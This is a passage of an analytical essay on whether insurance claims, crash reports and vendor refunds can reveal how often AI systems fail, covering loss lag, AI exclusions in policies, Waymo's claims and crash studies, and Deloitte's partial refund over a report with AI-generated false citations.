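| A self-driving car's error injures a passenger | 2.6 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A firm recalls a product that AI designed or made badly | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The survey's figures are less precise than their decimals make them look, because no scenario drew more than 19 responses. The association reports that 58% of those who answered about the wrong-advice scenario thought the loss could reach the policy's full limit, which fits 11 people out of 19.

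Many respondents found the questions hard to answer, partly because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI. Still, they were fairly unconcerned, and only 18% of responses called customers' risk management inadequate. These answers can't corroborate Allianz's low count, because underwriters who have seen few AI claims will tend to worry less, whatever the reason there are so few.

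Others are more worried about AI. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,338 respondents in 97 countries, ranked AI second among risks, with 32% of responses. A respondent can name AI as a leading risk without having lost anything to it.

### Losses that have not arrived yet

*Loss lag* is the delay between a failure and its cost appearing in a record. A client who receives a wrong tax calculation may learn of the error only when the tax authority checks the return two years later, and then spend another year arguing before making a claim. Allianz expects AI losses to follow this pattern, because losses have historically lagged behind the adoption of a technology.

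Actuaries study the lag between events and reports by sorting claims by the year of each. In the invented table below, the events of 2023 eventually lead to 100 claims. The events of each later year lead to twice as many claims as those of the year before, because firms double their use of AI each year while its reliability stays the same. Firms report 20% of claims in the year of the event, 40% one year later, 25% two years later and 15% three years later.

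| Year of event | Reported in 2023 | Reported in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 2024 | | 40 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2025 | | | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 2026 | | | | 160 | 640 |
| All years | 20 | 80 | 185 | 385 | 830 |

By the end of 2026, insurers have received 670 of the eventual 1,500 claims, or 45%. If use had stayed level, with 100 claims from each year's events, they would have received 265 of 400, or 66%. Fast adoption lowers the share received because more of the events are recent.

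The lag also distorts the trend. In the table, the number of claims insurers receive quadruples in 2024 and more than doubles in each of the next two years, although the number of events only doubles. The first few years of AI claims can therefore make failures seem to be growing faster than they are, which is another reason for caution about the increase lawyers' insurers reported.

To correct for lag, actuaries divide the claims received so far by the share that normally arrives in that time. For 2026, dividing 160 by 20% gives the correct total of 800. But an insurer can learn the 20% only from older years whose claims have all come in, and generative AI has few such years. An insurer that borrowed a figure of 40% from a line of business where claims arrive faster would predict only 400 claims.

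The lag between a failure and a claim could explain much of the low count in professional liability. It probably explains less in cyber insurance, because a firm usually notices quickly when its systems stop working. Businesses have used generative AI widely for several years, so claims for such failures should already be in the files.

Allianz predicts a wave of claims, citing a rise in public incidents. The AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, about two and a half times as many. More use may well bring more claims, but use grew much faster than incidents did, by Trout and colleagues' index, so these figures aren't evidence that each use has become riskier.

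### Losses under other names

Besides the losses hidden by silent cover, Allianz describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part, but nobody can prove it. Proof is difficult partly because a customer's AI may depend on several outside firms. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists model providers, datasets and cloud platforms among the places where a failure can begin.

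An insurer could estimate the number of hidden AI losses by taking a random sample of closed files, reading them in full and questioning the policyholders. Suppose it had closed 10,000 files, examined 300 and found that an AI error had caused the loss in six. The best estimate for all the files would be 200, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 430. The estimate would still miss cases in which the policyholder never realised an AI error had caused the loss.

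Insurers can also apply the AI label too freely, so better labels will not necessarily produce a better count. In 2025, according to African Eye Report, Michael Daum of Allianz Commercial said that a ransomware attack that progresses to data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one contained early. The November 2026 press release in LiveNews.co.nz gives the same ratio for an "AI-enhanced" ransomware attack. The release probably reused the earlier figure, since a new analysis of attacks that use AI would be unlikely to find an identical ratio. As criminals come to use AI routinely, insurers could relabel much of their cyber business as AI losses even though no customer's AI had failed.

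Some claims also fit more than one label. Hinton gives the example of a claim over a facial recognition tool that violates people's privacy, which an insurer could count as an AI claim, a privacy claim or both.

### What an absence of claims can prove

How far an empty file supports the view that costly AI failures are rare depends on how many customers the insurer has. Actuaries measure this in policy-years, where one policy-year is one firm insured for one year. Suppose an insurer has had no AI claims in *n* policy-years. If claims arrive independently at an average rate of λ per policy-year, the probability of seeing none is *e*^(−λ*n*). This falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

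λ ≈ 3/*n*

With 1,000 policy-years and no claims, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% a year, or three claims for every 1,000 firms. A first claim would raise that upper bound to about 0.47% (4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of policy-years), which is a smaller change than going from no claims to one might suggest.

This calculation assumes that the insurer has already received and recognised every AI claim. If handlers label only a share *s* of AI claims as such, and firms have so far reported only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes:

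λ ≈ 3/(*n* × *s* × *r*)

If handlers label only one AI claim in ten as AI-related, and firms have so far reported only one loss in five, the upper bound for the same 1,000 policy-years rises from 0.3% to 15% a year. An empty file could mean that AI losses are rare, or that they are up to fifty times as common but mostly unlabelled or not yet reported. An insurer has to measure *s* and *r* to tell which.

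Even a low upper bound on claims is compatible with frequent errors. In the invented chatbot example, 20,000 failures in a million conversations led to only three claims. A thousand firms with 1,000 conversations each would also have a million conversations in total. If none of them made a claim in a year, the upper bound would be three claims, the same number as in the example, so their chatbots could still be giving wrong answers in 2% of conversations.

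A further problem is that claims from customers who use the same model are not independent. Hinton quotes Michael Bruch of Allianz Commercial as saying that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue". Suppose a model develops a serious fault once every 20 years on average, and the fault harms every firm that uses it. An insurer then has about a 95% chance of a year without claims, whether it covers ten of those firms or 10,000. For faults of this kind, *n* is the number of years the model has been in use, so four years without claims would rule out only rates above 0.75 faults a year.

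Outsiders can't calculate any of these bounds unless insurers publish *n*, here the number of insured firms that use AI and how long they have used it. The Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters often don't know whether a customer uses AI at all. Driverless cars are an exception, because their operators record the miles the cars drive.

### Policies that exclude AI, cover it or leave it out

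Insurers are now rewriting the policies that determine which AI losses appear in their claims files. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, read the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators and published their findings in September 2026. They sorted insurers into three groups, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). An insurer can be in different groups for different lines of business.

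| Position on AI | Examples | Likely effect on claims files |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes it | Berkley's exclusion for specialty lines, which covers the use, development and deployment of AI and even statements about it | Few claims, because firms have little reason to report losses |
| Covers it | Munich Re, for faults including hallucination and bias; the specialists Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Claims that the insurer labels as AI, from a small number of firms |
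| Says nothing | Most of the market | Claims under ordinary codes |

RAND classed insurers as silent when its researchers found neither an exclusion nor express cover. A silent policy may still pay, but disputes are more likely.

Since January 2026 US insurers have also been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, wrote them for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three optional forms:

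- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Two figures of more than 80% can make these exclusions seem more widespread than the evidence shows. ISO's standard forms of all kinds appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. More than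 60 insurers have filed such exclusions, but Phillips (2026) points out in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* that not all of them have put the exclusions into use.

The ISO forms may also exclude fewer losses from coverage than their publicity suggests, because general liability insurance seldom covers a client's purely financial loss from bad advice, whether or not AI was involved. Berkley's exclusion could have a larger effect, because it applies to specialty lines and would exclude even a lawsuit over an executive's exaggerated claims about AI.

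Exclusions could make AI look safer even if no firm's AI has improved, as an invented example shows. An insurer covers 10,000 firms for a year. The 2,000 that use AI heavily each have a 3% chance of making an AI claim, and the other 8,000 each have a 0.5% chance. The insurer expects 60 claims from the heavy users and 40 from the rest, which is 1% of all the firms. If it excludes AI from the heavy users' policies, it receives only the other 40 claims, and the rate falls to 0.4% of all the firms. An analyst who knows about the exclusions and leaves out the 2,000 firms still gets 0.5%, half the original rate.

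Policy wording also affects whether anyone wants to mention AI, so the same event could produce three different records. If the policy doesn't mention AI, which is known as silent cover, the firm and the insurer may both have little to gain from establishing that a model was involved. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer can save money by showing that AI contributed to the loss, and the firm has a reason not to mention it. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim because someone used an AI tool, even if human error caused most of the damage. If the policy expressly covers AI, the firm wants to prove that AI was the cause.

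Policies that explicitly cover AI should still provide the best data, because the insurer knows which system it is insuring. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself, and that underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Such policies remain a small part of the market, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Claims on these policies will also tend to understate the average failure rate if insurers refuse to cover systems that perform badly in their checks.

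### Can insurers put a price on AI risk?

CSIS argues that insurers are withdrawing because they can't judge the risk. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which applied nine standard criteria for insurability to generative AI. CSIS says generative AI fails three of them: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry (firms know far more about their AI than their insurers do). CSIS is inconsistent about the other six, describing five as under strain in one place and all six as at risk in another.

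CSIS gives AI a fail on loss frequency because insurers lack data on how often losses happen and how much they cost, so the grade is not evidence that AI fails often. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report safety problems even when nobody has been hurt. Such a database could record failures that never become losses, if companies were willing to report them.

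In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of liability insurance already cover it silently, without naming AI, and that express AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the US. They recommend analysing AI liability in separate categories, since a problem with insuring bodily injury need not affect other kinds of harm.

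They may well be right about the market, because an insurer doesn't need a precise failure rate to sell a one-year policy with a low limit, and it can change the price at renewal. But cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent for anyone who wants data. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and says it never developed a way to verify how well customers managed their risks.

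### What insurers and brokers gain

Insurers can more easily justify higher prices, new exclusions or a separate AI policy if they stress AI risk. But they also have reasons to play it down, since doing so may keep customers who dislike exclusions and reassure investors about the silent cover already sold. Allianz calls current claims relatively calm but warns of a hidden mass of losses. The low count deserves more weight than the warning because it comes from actual claims and doesn't help Allianz sell AI cover. The size of the hidden losses is a guess, though a reasonable one given how insurers code claims.

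Specialist AI insurers have a stronger interest in raising alarm about AI losses. Trout wrote in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (January 2026) that "mounting AI-related losses" were reaching major insurers' balance sheets. Six months later, Allianz described the number of confirmed losses as "limited", which is hard to reconcile with Trout's claim. Trout discloses that he finished the research before he joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and that the company did not fund it.

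Companies that sell AI insurance have also helped write much of the research on gaps in ordinary policies:

- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company was behind the 90% figure for silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* quotes its description of these risks as "largely unpriced".
- Armilla worked with the reinsurance broker Lockton Re on a report about AI exposures. Its co-founder Baiju Devani told Carrier Management (2026) of "a growing gap" between the cover insurers intend to give and the cover they actually give.
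- Testudo contributed to a report from the broker Gallagher Re, Hill and Pocock, in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, which argues that traditional policies may not respond to some AI losses.

Their interest doesn't make the research wrong. RAND, which sells no insurance, also found that most policies say nothing about AI.

John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), though brokers have reason to dislike exclusions that leave them with less to sell. Neil Kessler, who runs the broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognise their exposure to AI, but that it may take real losses to persuade them to buy insurance (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). Brokers would presumably find the cover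 easier to sell if AI failures had already cost most of these businesses large sums.

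## What do insurance claims show about driverless cars?

Insurers usually can't turn claims involving AI into a rate, because they don't know how much their customers use AI. Driverless taxis are an exception because the operator logs every mile, state laws generally require liability insurance, and a collision tends to leave a damaged car and an owner who wants it repaired.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has by far the best data. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to *Safety Impact*, the web page where it publishes its crash rates. Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers. The larger study covers 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of the June 2026 total.

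### How the claims studies worked

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, counted third-party liability claims from 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. A third-party liability claim is a request for compensation from someone who holds the operator responsible for damage or injury.

The human baseline came from Swiss Re's data on private passenger cars, adjusted for mileage and postal code. Motor policies cover a period of time, so calculating claims per mile requires an estimate of how far the insured cars travel. If people drive 10% less than estimated, their true claim rate per mile is 11% higher than the calculated rate.

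An invented example shows why the postal codes matter. Suppose human drivers have five claims per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If they split their driving evenly, their average is 3.5. A robotaxi company that does 80% of its driving in the centre needs a baseline of 4.4, the average for human drivers with the same mix of places. The match is still imperfect, since insurers normally record where a private car is kept, and its owner may crash somewhere else.

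The researchers then made separate comparisons for property damage and bodily injury claims. Property damage claims are more common and give a firmer estimate of frequency, while bodily injury claims are better evidence of serious harm. One crash can produce both, so adding them together would count that crash twice.

Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. The difference is:

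1 − 0.78/3.26 = 0.76, or 76% fewer claims

At the human rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would have about one claim every 26 years. Waymo's rate amounts to only three claims over 3.8 million miles. With so few claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from 29% to 95%, even if we treat the human baseline as exact.

Waymo had no bodily injury claims, against a human rate of 1.11 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 4.2 claims over the same distance, and the chance of having none would be about 1.5%. This is decent evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, but not that it is near zero.

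Di Lillo and colleagues also found fewer claims over 35 million miles of testing with a trained employee behind the wheel. The larger sample makes the result more precise, but the result reflects the car and the employee together, and the employee may have prevented many of the car's mistakes from becoming crashes.

The second study extended the comparison to four cities. Waymo (2024) announced that it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, against a baseline of over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. At the first study's baseline rates, human drivers would have had about 82 property damage claims and 28 bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, which implies that Waymo had roughly ten property damage claims and two injury claims. Because two is such a small count, the reduction in injury claims is uncertain, with a range from about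 74% to 99%.

The second study also compared Waymo with a tougher group, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) explains that this benchmark represents recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group. Those figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, although rounding makes both estimates rough. Newer equipment can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

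### Objections to the claims studies

Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, and the company uses the results to promote its service. Outsiders also can't easily check the underlying insurance claims, since insurers don't publish them. It helps that Swiss Re supplied the human baseline, but an analysis without Waymo authors is a better answer to this objection.

A liability claim also requires somebody who thinks Waymo owes them money. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the driver behind will often get the blame, and the claim resulting from the robotaxi's mistake will go to another insurer. But liability claims also leave out most crashes in which a careless driver hits a stationary robotaxi, which is an advantage when estimating how often the system itself fails.

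People may also be more willing to claim against Waymo than against a private driver. Two private drivers can settle a dented bumper in cash, whereas someone hit by a robotaxi is dealing with a large company whose car recorded the crash. If people are more willing to claim against Waymo, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

Loss lag matters more for injuries than for property damage, because an injured person may need months of treatment before making a claim. The usual allowance for late claims is uncertain with so few claims. On the approximate counts above, one extra injury claim in the second study would lower the reduction from about 93% to 89%, and five would lower it to 75%. Late claims could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but it would take a great many to remove it.

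This problem would be worse in an updated study, because Waymo drove more than a third of its total miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo also changes its software, so claims from old miles may be complete but describe a system that the company no longer uses. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, asks in *Developing News* whether data on automated vehicles reflect their current software.

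Matching by postal code accounts for some differences in routes, but not all. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its driverless cars did not use freeways during the claims studies. We can therefore infer little about winter driving in Minneapolis from a good record on city streets in Phoenix.

### Crash reports give an independent check

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The requirement, called a standing general order, originally covered even minor contact, so the reports include many incidents that ordinary drivers would not mention to the police or an insurer.

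Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used these reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, and none works for Waymo. Teoh and Kidd have written methodological guidance with Waymo researchers, but the three did this analysis themselves.

Three researchers began with 1,692 records from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those on private property, those under manual driving and those that weren't really crashes left 736. All three then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a driver.

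Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| Source | Waymo miles | What it counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
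|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 0.78 | 3.26 | −76% |
| | | Bodily injury claims | 0 | 1.11 | −100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| | | Injury crashes among them | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

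The crash reports also help with part of the objection about liability, because they include crashes that were someone else's fault. If Waymo's cars often braked without reason, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, although the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

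A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers reached a similar conclusion. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) examined 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. It found no type in which Waymo had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers.

### Where the crash comparisons are weakest

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but the human rate for the San Francisco area is only 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' data.

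Part of the gap comes from crashes not reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. The same correction would raise 1.27 to about 1.87. In Phoenix, it raises Teoh and colleagues' 1.33 to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark of 1.95. But in San Francisco, the figures still differ by a factor of about 3.6.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues' urban area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected rate for the wider area. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer for typical robotaxi routes in dense districts, but the headline percentage deserves some caution because it changes so much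 with the area used for comparison.

The judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report is another weak point. The federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues marked "no", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 68% of those marked "yes". If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, more than the 64 the researchers counted. Waymo's rate would then be about 1.7 per million miles, or 59% below the human rate. This estimate may be too high, because police involvement doesn't always lead to a police report, but it gives an idea of how much the judgement could matter.

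Operators write the crash descriptions in their federal reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read these descriptions from every operator. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only seven. Jang attributes the errors to the way operators frame events. Human readers may be less misled by that framing, but they have to work from the same text.

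When a driverless car is empty, fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' count had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also 82% less frequent. This is a good reply for crash rates, but the injury percentages still don't measure driving skill alone.

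*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. Automated vehicles did better in most situations but, as Jang reports, had 5.25 times the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds when turning. The study has no mileage data and mixes driverless cars with supervised ones, so it doesn't contradict the lower rates per mile. But it suggests that a system can do well on average and still perform badly in some situations.

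Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Zipper (2026), in the Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers "We Don't Know". Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in roughly one fatal crash every 45 million miles, so even 271.3 million miles would produce only about six at the human rate.

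### One company's record is not an industry's

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other operators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares early driverless services in San Francisco, counting minor crashes as well as serious ones. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, close to the 15.5 for Uber's human drivers. Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its commercial one. These rates come from only 14 crashes at Waymo and 44 at Cruise, but the fourfold gap between the companies is too large to attribute to chance.

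Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise later settled with the regulator for failing to report the crash fully, which shows that a company can leave out the worst part of a crash even though crashes themselves are hard to hide.

Among the operators that Teoh and colleagues studied, only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates probably come from one of the safer fleets. The regulator could fix this by requiring every operator to report its miles by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. Since June 2025, the regulator's order on which crashes companies must report has set minimum levels of property damage, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily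 mean that the cars have improved.

### Cars that assist a human driver

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses insurance claims to study features that help a human driver. It pools data from many US insurers and learns from carmakers which individual vehicles have a given feature. It then compares claims per insured vehicle-year for cars of the same model with and without the feature, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and where the car is kept.

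This design reduces the bias that comes from comparing new cars with old ones, whose owners may drive quite differently. It can't remove the bias entirely, because people who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful in ways that insurers don't record.

The institute has found clear reductions in claims for automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a collision is imminent. The evidence is much weaker for partial automation, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. Studies of BMW and Nissan vehicles that the two institutes published in 2024 found no convincing evidence that these systems prevented crashes.

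Insurers usually know that a car has a driver-assistance system but not whether it was on. Suppose drivers use it mainly on motorways, where 10% of their crashes happen. Even if it prevented half of the motorway crashes, total claims would fall by only 5%, which is hard to detect among the other differences between drivers.

The claims also can't show how often partial automation makes mistakes. A car that drifts out of its lane once an hour will produce no claims if the driver always steers it back. Similarly, a company that uses a chatbot may have a clean record because its employees correct the chatbot's answers before sending them.

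### How close do claims come to a failure rate?

Even for Waymo, the rate depends on which events we count. In Teoh and colleagues' data, its driverless cars had about 7.4 reported crashes of any kind per million miles. Of these, 1.28 per million miles, or 64 crashes in total, were possibly worth reporting to the police. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 and may have been in another five. So the system probably did something wrong, with a fairly serious result, in 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million miles, or one every five to ten million miles.

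Property damage claims were more frequent than that, at roughly 0.4 per million miles in the second Swiss Re study if we apply the first study's baseline. This makes sense, because people claim for minor damage that they wouldn't report to the police. But all these figures leave out errors that don't cause a collision, such as a robotaxi running a red light at an empty junction. For driverless cars, claims therefore give a good estimate of how often the system causes costly crashes, but only a lower bound on how often it drives badly.

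The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a US trade body, says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A car that rarely crashes can still be expensive to insure if its crashes damage costly sensors or lead to product liability lawsuits.

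Several conditions make even this limited estimate possible, and most of them fail for chatbots and software agents.

| Condition | Driverless taxis | Chatbots and software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the amount of use | Waymo publishes its miles by city | Vendors log conversations and tasks but seldom publish totals that insurers can match to claims |
| Units of use are comparable | A mile in one district carries similar risks for any driver | One conversation may be a joke and the next a question about tax |
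| A human baseline exists | Insurers and police have long records of human crashes | Few firms know how often their employees gave customers wrong answers |
| Errors that do harm are visible | A collision leaves damage, and sensors record it | A plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed |
| Insurance is in place | The law generally requires liability cover | Cover is mostly voluntary, and some policies exclude AI |
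| The operator must report | A federal order requires crash reports | No comparable duty covers ordinary wrong answers |
| Records show what was in control | Logs show whether the automation was driving | A model, a vendor's software and an employee may all have contributed |

A company could choose to meet some of these conditions. If it uses both a chatbot and human staff to answer the same kinds of customer queries, it could assign the queries at random, then compare complaints and compensation per thousand conversations. It would then know how much the chatbot was used and have a human baseline.

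## What do refunds and vendor contracts show?

A company may compensate customers for its chatbot's wrong answers and then want the chatbot's vendor to reimburse it. The company and the vendor can settle this without a court or an insurer, so vendor payments could reveal smaller failures than lawsuits or insurance claims do, but few of these payments become public.

| Route | What triggers it | Do outsiders learn of it? |
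|---|---|---|
| Refund | The customer complains, and the vendor agrees to repay some or all of the fee | Rarely, unless the customer is a public body or talks to the press |
| Service credit | The service misses a promised level, and the vendor takes money off a later bill | Almost never |
| Fee withheld under outcome pricing | The AI does not complete the task, as the contract defines completion | No, because only the customer's billing data show it |
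| Vendor's performance guarantee | The AI misses a promised score, or the customer is dissatisfied, within a set period | Vendors advertise the terms but not the payments |
| Insured guarantee | A model misses an accuracy target written into an insurance policy | Seldom, because the insurer keeps the claims data |

Service credits usually compensate for downtime, so a customer may get nothing for a chatbot that stays online but gives wrong answers all month. Some AI vendors also offer credits when their product underperforms. According to 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*, a Chinese article on software pricing, the coding-agent company Cognition offers business customers up to $10 million in credits if its agent's work is worth less than they paid.

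### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained references to research that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

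Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media to the false references, according to The Republic's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released letters under freedom of information law, including a journalist's 22 August email to the department with a welfare academic's list of errors. The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had never written them.

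Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code. But Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI just before publication, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They gave the AI tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, but the tools got some of the citations wrong. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A further review after the journalist's enquiry found more errors.

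The letter also claimed that Deloitte had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had not mentioned generative AI. If the department is right, it knew about the errors before it knew that AI was involved. A less persistent client might have recorded them as transcription mistakes.

On 8 September the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract value. It said that the payment had been meant for a report that met professional standards, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The government withheld the amount from the public until Deloitte had paid. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance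 Department then disclosed the amount at a Senate hearing and admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media.

The size of the refund is a poor measure of how serious the errors were, because it depended on how the contract divided the payments. If the department had agreed to pay in two equal instalments, the same errors might have led to a refund of A$220,000. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, and the department kept the corrected report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists further corrections on 3 February 2026, months after the refund.

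### How later cases came to light

In November 2025 the Canadian news outlet The Independent found similar errors in a C$1.6 million health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Its article, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, reported that the plan cited research papers that did not exist. Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reports at least four false citations and mentions no refund. The province still defends the plan, saying the citations did not affect its forecasting model. The accounting regulator declined to investigate because the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company, which the regulator does not oversee.

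A third government case, in New Zealand, is less clearly an AI failure. In a report that cost NZ$435,000, Deloitte told Wellington's council that it had 330 excess staff. Deloitte turned out to have double-counted some employees, and the mayor said in a radio interview that AI had written much of the report, according to *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (RNZ, 2026). Deloitte has not offered a refund, according to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026). But people can easily make the same mistake without AI, so the mayor's remark doesn't establish that AI caused it.

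KPMG and PwC, two other large consultancies, published faulty reports to promote themselves. KPMG withdrew one about AI agents after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service denied what it said about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*). PwC's marketing reports also contained AI hallucinations, according to The Irish Times (2026, *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations*). No client had paid for these reports, so there was no fee to refund.

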